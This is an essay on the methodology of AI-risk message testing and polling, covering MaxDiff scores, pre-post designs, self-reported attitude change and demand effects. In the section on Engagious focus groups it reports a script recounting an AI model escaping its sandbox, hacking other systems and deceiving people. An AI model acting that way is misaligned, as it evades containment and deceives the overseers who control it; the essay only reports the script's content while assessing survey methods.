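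ITIF missed a worse question, in which Blue Rose Research asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers. The options were a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (49%) or a tax on people with more than $50 million (27%). Anyone who preferred ordinary taxes, or no programme, could only say "not sure". Blue Rose headed these results with the claim that voters want those who benefit from AI to pay. Another question on the same slide gives that claim some support, since 55% said companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for lost jobs. The tax question adds almost no support, because both taxes it offered fell on the rich or on AI companies.

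ITIF's charge of loaded language is mostly wrong. It says the poll primed respondents by describing the economy as "already rigged for the elite" and then presented 64% agreement as confirmation. That phrase comes from a summary slide that Blue Rose Research wrote for readers of the report. In December 2025, three months before the main AI survey, respondents chose between a statement that America is rigged for the elite (64%) and one that it is mostly fair for everyone (26%). Priming within each survey can't be ruled out, because Blue Rose didn't publish the order of the questions.

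Some evidence suggests that naming AI inflated worry. In the March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, while 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. The risk of losing a job to AI can't be greater than the risk of losing it for any reason, so people were apparently reacting to the mention of AI, as they often do when a question names a danger.

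ITIF has a stronger case when it complains that Blue Rose mixed up general worries about the cost of living with worries about AI. Blue Rose states in its summary that voters see the two as "one unified threat", but it published no question about whether people connect them. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen the most. The "rigged" question doesn't mention AI, and Blue Rose reused the result in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), slides for the climate coalition America Is All In. Blue Rose also claims in the summary that 57% of Americans find the world too fast to keep up with, but the only matching result in the report is that 57% think *AI* is advancing too fast.

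ITIF accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who think AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, and burying the finding that people are about evenly split on AI's development, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". The even split gets more space, with a breakdown by age, sex and race, and the 69% isn't in the opening summary.

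ITIF left out a third result on that slide. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. ITIF treats the 44 to 41 split as the public's real view, but on this slightly different subject pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. ITIF also dismisses the 69% as an answer to "a science-fiction hypothetical". Because the question was hypothetical, the result can't show how many people expect such an AI. But leading AI companies say they are trying to build one, so it is reasonable to ask what people think of that.

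The most serious charge concerns a script for a video advertisement, which Blue Rose printed as an example of an effective message. It opens with the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Neither the script nor Blue Rose gives a source for this projection, and ITIF says mainstream economic research has produced nothing close to it. Unless Blue Rose has a source, the script fails AAPOR's test for misleading statements, even though the firm was open about its partisan aim.

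ITIF has its own stake in how people see these results. It argues that making life more affordable requires productivity growth, which inevitably eliminates some jobs, and it would rather the government help displaced workers find new jobs than restrain the technology. It has also publicised its own polls, including one in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). To its credit, ITIF also mentioned worries about jobs in that headline and reported in the first paragraph that 66% expected AI to increase unemployment.

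Blue Rose doesn't appear to have replied publicly to ITIF. Its results reached a wider audience as news about public opinion. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* fairly summarizes the story Blue Rose told, but Blue Rose published no question about whether AI increases inequality.

### What a test of a false message measures

A test with random assignment can measure a message's effect whether or not the message is true. Suppose 60% of people who watch a false advertisement support a job guarantee, compared with 50% of a control group. If the groups are large enough, the advertisement raised support by about 10 points, whatever the sponsor's motives. But the 60% doesn't show what the public thinks, because the public hasn't watched the advertisement. The control group's 50% is the better estimate of public opinion, provided the question is fair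 and the sample resembles the public.

The Chamber's 46% opposition measures neither thing, because every respondent had just read the case against the bill.

Blue Rose reports experiments on its videos, so its estimates of their effects may well be sound. But those experiments measure the effect of a whole video, and the video with the false claim also promised guaranteed jobs, free healthcare premiums and protection from losing your home. ITIF therefore overstates the result when it says that Blue Rose measured how well the *false claim* moves voters. To isolate the effect of the claim about jobs, Blue Rose would have to test a second version with a defensible figure. If that version moved voters as much, even a campaign that cared only about winning would have no reason to use the false one.

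### The objection to testing itself

Some critics object to message tests even when the messages are true. In 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the *AI Panic* newsletter, attacked tests by the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that warn of extinction. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises her argument that the groups were looking for the wording that would most alarm each audience, to win support for severe restrictions on AI. They had found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

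Weiss-Blatt (2026) sees these tests as part of a well-funded effort to spread panic, and in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned about existential risk. The Campaign for AI Safety was much smaller. In its 2023 newsletter, founder Nik Samoylov reported a balance of $2,073.24 and a test advertisement on local radio in Cairns, Australia. He said openly that his surveys were meant to find narratives and billboards that would persuade people to support a moratorium on more capable AI, and he invited readers to send in their own narratives.

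Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, renewed the complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He compares the result to fear of nuclear power, a fear he blames for millions of deaths from air pollution. Ng also takes a side in the policy dispute, supporting a federal law that would override state limits on AI development.

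His example was a large study by a UK group, almost certainly a March 2026 experiment by Social Change Lab, which researches social movements. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the experiment measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and extinction scored 14.

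Ng doesn't dispute these findings and uses them to predict which arguments his opponents will make next. Weiss-Blatt's headline on what seems to be the same study, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, was that doomsday warnings don't concern or mobilise the public. Both critics evidently think that message tests can work. Their objection is ethical, so a flaw in a test's method wouldn't strengthen it.

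Samoylov meets Ng's standard of sincerity fairly well, because he had settled on his goal before he tested anything. Tailoring words to each party is ordinary politics, but it becomes misleading if the words change the proposal. "Dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" mean different things, and someone could want to stop only one of them.

The forum post is closer to what Ng has in mind. Its writer, a tech founder, takes extinction seriously but wants campaigners to lead with nearer harms, such as data centres and AI companions for children. The writer agrees that these are "a long way from the frontier governance and safeguards" that are needed. People who join a campaign over their electricity bills might then help to build support for policies they never considered. The writer answers that the nearer harms are real, and that people who start paying attention to one will go on to learn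 about the rest. That defence is reasonable if campaigners tell their recruits about the larger aim as openly as the writer does on the forum.

Testers mainly defend their work by saying that it draws on concern the public already has. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab argues that most people already worry about AI and want stronger rules, but few take part in campaigns, and that without tests, campaigners and funders have to guess what would get more people involved. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that governing AI well requires public engagement. Much of the evidence for existing concern comes from polls that prompt people with a danger, which weakens this defence. But campaigns that don't test their messages still send them, and may never notice if they backfire. One reader of Samoylov's newsletter feared that mass outreach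 could do serious harm, but was "especially excited about narrative testing".

Others who run tests decline to take a side. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with short stories about AI and makes no judgement about whether raising concern is good. It also warns that vividness can go too far. Its possible example, the television series *Chernobyl* and nuclear power, is much like Ng's.

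Anyone who objects to searching for messages that alarm people should also object to searching for messages that reassure them. Teneo searched for reassuring messages in its experiment with arguments for AI, subtitled "Winning the AI Argument in the UK". Ng criticises AI companies that exaggerate danger to block open-source competitors, but he doesn't mention tests like Teneo's.

Social Change Lab's experiment may conflict with the pollsters' own rules. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, producing more than 850 signatures. This is better evidence than asking people whether they would sign one, but the signatures are also useful to a campaign, and AAPOR's code forbids political campaigning under the guise of research. Whether the experiment was acceptable depends on what the researchers told participants beforehand and what they did with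 the signatures.

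## Whether rating a message as compelling shows that it persuades

Few AI message tests ask people to sign a real petition. More often, researchers ask how convincing a message is (its "perceived persuasiveness") or which of several messages people prefer, and the sponsor treats the answers as a guide to what will change minds or get people to act. Perceived persuasiveness is cheap and quick to measure, but it is much less clear that researchers can use it to distinguish persuasive messages from merely likeable ones.

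The Seismic Foundation's MaxDiff test relied on this kind of judgement. The foundation ran it in October 2025 with the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

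Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". These are claims about how messages affect people, which MaxDiff scores can't support.

### How MaxDiff scores work

In the simplest version of MaxDiff, a message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. In this invented example, the last two columns give two different results that a randomised experiment might find for those messages, compared with a control group:

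| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Effect on support for AI rules, experiment A | Effect, experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 | +12 points | 0 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | +11 points | 0 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 | +10 points | 0 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 | +9 points | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | | |

Each answer adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores always sum to zero. Unless every message ties, at least one must score below zero, even if all of them persuade. In experiment A, the extinction message raises support by 9 points despite scoring −40. In experiment B, no message changes anyone's view, yet the jobs message scores +40.

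Seismic's test had the same structure on a larger scale, with 15,945 best picks and 15,945 worst picks. The low score for existential risk means respondents preferred the other messages. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the messages about existential risk or jobs raised concern, lowered it or did nothing.

A score near zero can also mean different things. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, a survey of 147 people, a warning about asthma scored close to zero because almost nobody picked it as the most or least effective. Two of Seismic's mental health messages also averaged zero, but respondents picked those as best and worst about equally often. A campaign could reasonably drop the first kind of message and try the second on a narrower audience.

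Trippenbach and colleagues make a good case for MaxDiff as a way of ranking messages. It separates messages that would score alike on a rating scale, cancels out differences between harsh and lenient judges, and is much easier than putting 18 messages in order. Their argument that the method resembles real life because people have to prioritise is weaker, since voters usually see one warning about AI at a time and rarely compare four side by side.

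A ranking also covers only the themes the researchers thought of. Environmental harms did far better than extinction in Social Change Lab's British experiment, but none of Seismic's six themes was environmental.

### From preference to mobilisation

Trippenbach and colleagues say in one place that respondents pick the most compelling message, and in another that the aim is to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Even if respondents chose with those actions in mind, they were only predicting what they would do.

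The researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt such predictions for the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could rank first because it describes people's biggest worry and still not get them to do anything about AI policy.

The paper's best evidence about behaviour comes from Google searches rather than its message test. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park later that year. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been confiding in a chatbot. This fits the argument that concrete harms get more attention than abstract ones, though Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are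 volatile and may not predict lasting activism.

The paper's abstract also overstates the ranking by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the results, existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

### Three messages per theme

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error in the individual scores is small. The choice of messages adds more uncertainty, because three sentences had to represent everything a campaign might say about a theme.

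One of the mental health messages was a very short story about an AI that was "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". Respondents disliked it so much that it brought the whole theme's average below zero. If two messages score 0 and a third scores −30, for example, the theme averages −10, and anyone who sees only the average will think that people don't respond to warnings about mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed this problem and reported that the theme averages zero without that message. But any theme looks better without its weakest message, so a fair comparison would drop the weakest message from each of the six themes.

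*Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* describes a related mistake, using a single message to represent a category, which communication researchers call the case-category confound. Three messages per theme are better than one, but still few. Recruiting more respondents wouldn't help, because the uncertainty about a theme's average depends on how many messages it contains. Halving that uncertainty would take 12 messages per theme instead of three.

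Results for one set of messages often don't hold for another. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing messages, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side. These choices made little difference to persuasiveness on average, and writers couldn't count on either option to do better in their next message. Seismic's storytelling message about therapy may have failed because of the story, the subject or that particular sentence, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

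The result for children is the most likely to hold for other messages, since its three scores varied least. Social Change Lab's result also gives some outside support to the low rank of existential risk, so it is plausible that most people find extinction warnings less appealing than warnings about nearer harms. These results aren't evidence that extinction warnings are useless, or that Seismic's best sentence about jobs would beat a new one about children.

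### A dummy argument that people found compelling

Seismic's respondents chose between real warnings, while AI Impacts also tested a fake one. Its surveys reached about 570 Americans over four rounds. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten of the eleven arguments were real. AI Impacts also introduced the fake one as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

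Respondents rated this dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising estimates of the danger. A sponsor who chose arguments by rating would have ranked it above eight arguments about actual risks.

The exact order of the arguments is uncertain because all the average ratings fell between 2 and 3, and only about 45 people read each argument in the main survey. Some respondents may also have meant that the claim about music was believable, which it is. This is a problem with the question, because "compelling" can mean that an argument seems true or that it changes how people see the danger. Across all the arguments, ratings and changes in estimates were only loosely related. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

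In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. Many who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall, but by only about 1.3 points on average in the main survey. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of assigning people at random and the first round was very small, but a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. A message that persuades people only when they don't see counterarguments is a poor choice for a campaign, even if they rate it as compelling.

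The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. As a reader of the results pointed out, it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, while the median respondent had started at 11%. People who believed the experts therefore had a good reason to lower their estimates, so the argument may have persuaded them in a direction that a safety campaign wouldn't want.

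The answer format also mattered. Respondents entered their estimates with a slider, in a text box or with buttons that showed ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower starting estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those with a slider changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. A sponsor could make the public look more frightened by avoiding buttons, or make an argument seem to change more people's minds by using a slider.

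### How well ratings predict persuasion

Research on other subjects gives similar grounds for doubt. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, reviewed 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measurements of actual effectiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

The evidence from advertising is similar. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing (trying out advertisements on consumers) identified the better of two advertisements 59% of the time, compared with 55% for expert judgement. The study measured whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, so this is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

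Defenders of ratings often cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. O'Keefe objects that such correlations compare people, while a campaign has to choose between messages. An invented example with six readers shows the difference. Three people read message A, three read message B, and all of them rate their message and then state their support for AI rules on a ten-point scale:

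| | Ratings | Average rating | Later support, same readers | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Message B | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 7 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.83, even though message A gets the better ratings and message B produces more support. This can easily happen in practice, because people who already favour AI rules tend to be impressed by an argument for them and still favour them afterwards. The correlation would be positive even if neither message had changed anyone's mind.

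*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* notes that the dispute continues, and defenders of ratings have newer evidence. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit and made viewers less susceptible to vaping by the last visit, so the higher ratings went to the more effective messages. But telling anti-vaping advertisements from control videos is easier than ranking several good advertisements, which is what campaigns usually want to do.

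Ma and colleagues also found that the advertisements' effect on vaping was more closely linked to whether viewers thought the ads would influence behaviour than to whether they thought the ads held attention or were otherwise worth processing. If that holds for AI messages, asking "Would this make you contact your representative?" may be more useful than asking whether a message is compelling, although respondents would still only be predicting what they would do.

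Ratings should also be judged with some allowance for how hard it is to pick the more persuasive message. If two messages are about equally effective, no method can reliably pick the better one, and O'Keefe and Hoeken's review suggests that many differences are small. But a sponsor who announces a clear winner between such messages based on ratings is still misleading people.

Professional judgement isn't a good substitute. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, along with 21,247 members of the public, to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the practitioners did no better than laypeople.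 Both groups were barely better than chance. An experienced consultant's or safety campaigner's belief about whether an AI slogan works is therefore weak evidence.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Some researchers try to measure persuasion more directly by asking respondents whether a message changed their view. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, did this in a pilot study with 100 Americans. Each person read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation. Wilson concluded that influencing public perception of AI risk is "highly tractable".

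Wilson didn't ask people how concerned they were before they read anything, and had no control group. The 79% is the share who said their concern had increased. Twenty of the 100 were friends and family, who may have wanted to be encouraging.

Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that when people are asked how much their view has changed, they often report what they currently think instead. Someone who was already very worried about AI may choose "more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned".

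In one of Graham and Coppock's experiments, respondents read about a little-known Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment, which he denied. Among those asked how the accusation affected their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to back him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also randomly gave other people the same profile with or without the accusation, and asked how likely they were to support him. Contrary to the self-reports, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably wouldn't have voted for him anyway, but it lowered Republican support by about two points on a seven-point scale.

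In 12 of 20 such comparisons, self-reported change had the opposite sign to the experimental result, and the paper's later *Errata* do not change that figure. Some of the true effects were close to zero, which makes the sign easy to get wrong, but guessing would have done about as well. Polls often use these self-report questions, especially to ask how a candidate's position would affect people's votes, as Toscano and Stone did for positions on AI.

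Graham and Coppock propose asking respondents for their opinion, and then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This counterfactual format gave an effect with the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. It also tends to produce less dramatic results. When SurveyMonkey asked about a new variant of COVID-19, 39% of people said in the usual format that it had made them more concerned, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. People still misjudge what they would have thought, so a control group is better where possible.

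In AI Impacts' main survey, by contrast, only 20% of people raised their estimates. The survey used different arguments and questions from Wilson's, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Wilson's 79%. But the gap is so wide that self-reporting probably accounts for a good part of it.

Wilson also misreads the pilot's effect size for concern (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact. In this analysis, Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would be zero even if all four had made readers much more worried, as long as they did so equally. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, so the pilot shows neither that the texts worked nor which one worked best.

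### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Even a properly measured change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or farm animals. A control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling, with a model. Participants counted as signing only if they submitted the petition form with their name and email address.

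The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

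Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased petition signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model combine every technique raised it by 23.7. A campaign that measured only attitudes would have picked the least effective strategy for its petition, although even that one worked well.

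The correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few versions. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The case is stronger because, in both experiments, versions from which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of about 0.85, but didn't produce more signatures. Facts seem to change people's opinions without making them much more likely to act.

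By contrast, O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies of 22 message variations and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. O'Keefe doubts that ratings can identify the better message, but he is much more optimistic about measured attitudes. His evidence covers far more studies than Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments, which used conversations instead of slogans and included no petition about catastrophic AI risk. For an ordinary comparison between two AI risk messages, a randomised test of attitudes is probably a reasonable guide to which would change behaviour more.

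Campaigns that want signatures should be more careful, because the people whose opinions change may not be the people who act. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes shifted mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Seismic hopes to mobilise particular groups who worry about AI and often take part in civic life, so a ranking by the general public is an indirect way to choose messages for them. Seismic could learn more by randomly assigning members of those groups to see one message or none, then offering everyone the same real petition.

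## Tests without a comparison group and respondents who guess the purpose

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether news coverage makes people think AI is more likely to cause human extinction. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, recruiting participants through the online platform Prolific. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

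All 500 people saw a warning, so nobody knows what their second answers would have been without one. The arguments may have persuaded them, but they were also asked the same question again just after a warning about extinction, so many could probably tell which answer the researchers hoped for. Changing an answer for that reason is called a demand effect. Some people may also have anchored, which means they drifted towards a number they had just seen. If an article mentions a 20% chance of disaster, a reader who first guessed 2% may move up without giving the argument much thought. Anyone who has spent several minutes thinking about AI will also find it easier to imagine AI doing harm, at least until they think about something else.

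A pre-post design measures only the total:

change in the average = effect of the arguments + guessing the purpose + anchoring + having AI on one's mind

The Observatory's other measure was even more exposed to the last of these problems. Respondents listed three events that could cause human extinction, and more than 90% didn't mention AI at first. After they saw an article or video warning about AI, an average of 40% added it or moved it up their list. But by then everyone had also answered a question about AI causing extinction, so some of them would probably have added AI without the article or video.

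The Observatory also counted rises but not falls. It recorded an effect if AI moved up someone's list or their percentage went up, and "no effect" for everybody else, including people whose estimates fell. This method would have greatly exaggerated the persuasion in AI Impacts' survey, where falls offset most of the rises. The rise in the average from 13.5% to 20.3% doesn't have this fault, because the average includes the falls.

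The Observatory's comparison of videos and articles is in one way better evidence than its headline result. Videos raised estimates by about 4.8 points more than articles did. Both audiences answered twice and could guess the purpose, so those influences should largely cancel out. But the Observatory doesn't report assigning people to videos or articles at random, and the materials differed in tone. One video's title called it Elon Musk's "LAST WARNING", while an article in the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* urged readers to think about AI because it would determine our future. Musk's presence may therefore explain more of the gap than the video format does.

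The Observatory may still be right that such coverage raises concern. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, which did use random assignment, articles about catastrophe shifted readers' views substantially. But the 6.8-point figure is unreliable, and a campaign shouldn't quote it as the effect of its message.

### An audience that chose to come

Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate rose by almost the same amount at the Harvard book talk in March 2026, from 50.5% to 56.9%. This audience started with a much higher average than the Observatory's respondents, probably because people who go to a talk about extinction are already unusually worried about it.

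About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 answered both. Another 40 answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them. If none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if the true ratio of rises to falls is the one they observed than if rises and falls are equally likely. This practically rules out chance, but it doesn't help distinguish persuasion from social pressure, since either would produce more rises than falls.

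The better evidence for persuasion is who changed their answers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. We would expect this if the talk gave newcomers arguments that experts already knew, whereas a wish to please the speaker should have affected experts too. However, newcomers may also be less sure of their answers and so easier for a sympathetic crowd to sway. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have changed people's idea of how much they had known.

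The event was less one-sided than a video of Musk, because Kestin moderated and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The survey was also anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to agree. The pattern makes it likely that the talk persuaded some newcomers, but we can't work out how many.

### A script that changed between focus groups

The dial tests by Engagious had a different problem. The researchers compared separate sessions in which participants heard different scripts. In late July 2026, conservative and liberal men and women heard a script citing warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

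Engagious rewrote the script for a second round in August, replacing the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the new material had a "sizable persuasive effect".

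This conclusion doesn't follow, because too much else changed between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored better. Engagious suggests that the mention of science fiction may explain why the August groups brought up so many films, but it doesn't consider whether that mention also made the script more persuasive.

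The two rounds also took place on different dates, apparently with different people. In small groups, one talkative sceptic in July could have made catastrophic risk seem implausible to everyone else. The effect of one such person depends on the number of participants, which Engagious doesn't give. If each round had four groups of a dozen, fewer than 50 people heard each script. Engagious also doesn't name its client. It publishes no dial scores, so readers can't tell how large "sizable" is.

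Even if the incident did make the difference, a campaign that only wants votes for the six proposed policies might not need the new script. The script seems to have made catastrophe more plausible, but participants in the first round already supported those policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The opposing script is another weak point. Engagious describes the script's claims about health, food and the economy as "miraculous" and its arguments as weak, so beating it isn't much of a test. A harder test would use an argument like Teneo's about better public services, which raised support for AI in a randomised experiment.

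Dial tests are still a good way to get ideas, and the incident deserves a proper test. A simple test would randomly give each person one of four scripts, with or without the incident and with or without the line about science fiction. Comparing the four would show what each change does and whether the incident works only for people who have heard the science fiction line first.

### How demand effects arise

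The psychologist Martin Orne described demand effects in 1962. He argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects", using whatever clues they have to work out what the researcher expects and then doing it. To do this, respondents have to notice that they are in an experiment, guess which answer the researcher expects, and want to help. Some won't care, and a few will do the opposite out of irritation.

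For a long time researchers worried about this without measuring it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, measured it by telling a random selection of respondents what the study was meant to show. If people want to help, the message should appear to work better among those who know the hypothesis. In this invented example, the figures are support for AI rules:

| | Control group | Saw a warning | Persuasion effect |
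|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the hypothesis | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Told the hypothesis | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Telling respondents the hypothesis adds two points to the persuasion effect. If it had raised their answers by five points whether or not they received the warning, the effect would still be eight points, because subtracting the control group's answers removes anything that affects both groups equally.

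Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, an article about a white supremacist rally either stressed free speech or didn't. Some respondents got no information about the experiment's purpose, some got a hint and some got the full hypothesis. In two of the experiments, different groups were told opposite hypotheses. About a third of respondents who got no information picked the correct purpose from a list of six or seven. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised that share by 10 to 22 points but didn't make the results more favourable to the researchers' hypothesis.

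They then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 points in an experiment about attacking a foreign country and by about five points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among people recruited by the survey company Qualtrics. So some respondents can produce the desired result, but they seem to do it only when paid.

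Economists have measured how much people change their responses when told what the researchers expect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) told some people that the researchers expected participants to do more of something, such as working or giving money away, and told others that they expected less. If these instructions are stronger than any hint in an ordinary study, the answer people would give without any pressure lies between the two groups' results. Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about six or seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

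When the researchers said "You will do us a favor" instead, the gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 30 points on the same question. The conversion to points is rough because most tasks were economic games, not opinion questions. But the contrast shows that people hardly react to learning what a researcher expects and react a good deal to a direct request.

Newer work is also mostly reassuring. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could distort results by asking one group to answer higher as a favour and the other to answer lower. They ran four classic experiments with students and two online samples. Three of these experiments normally find a real difference between groups, and even this pressure didn't remove or reverse it. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*,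 de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

Researchers can also check whether people who tend to give flattering answers about themselves show larger effects. In the field experiment reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73% of participants recognized that one aim was to understand how creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used official records to identify the 28% who said they had voted in the 2024 election but hadn't. If a wish to look good had produced the results, these people should have shown larger effects, but theirs were nearly identical to everyone else's.

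### Where the reassurance stops

These findings support large online experiments with a control group, because they show that knowing the purpose rarely changes the difference between two randomly assigned groups. A campaign can't use them to defend a pre-post test, which asks everyone the same question before and after they see the message. With no control group to compare against, even a modest urge to please is counted as part of the message's effect. Asking the same question twice also makes the purpose easier to guess.

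They apply even less to talks and focus groups. Mummolo and Peterson expected small demand effects partly because people fill in online surveys alone, without cues from a researcher's face or tone of voice. At Harvard the researchers were on stage, and in a focus group the moderator is in the room.

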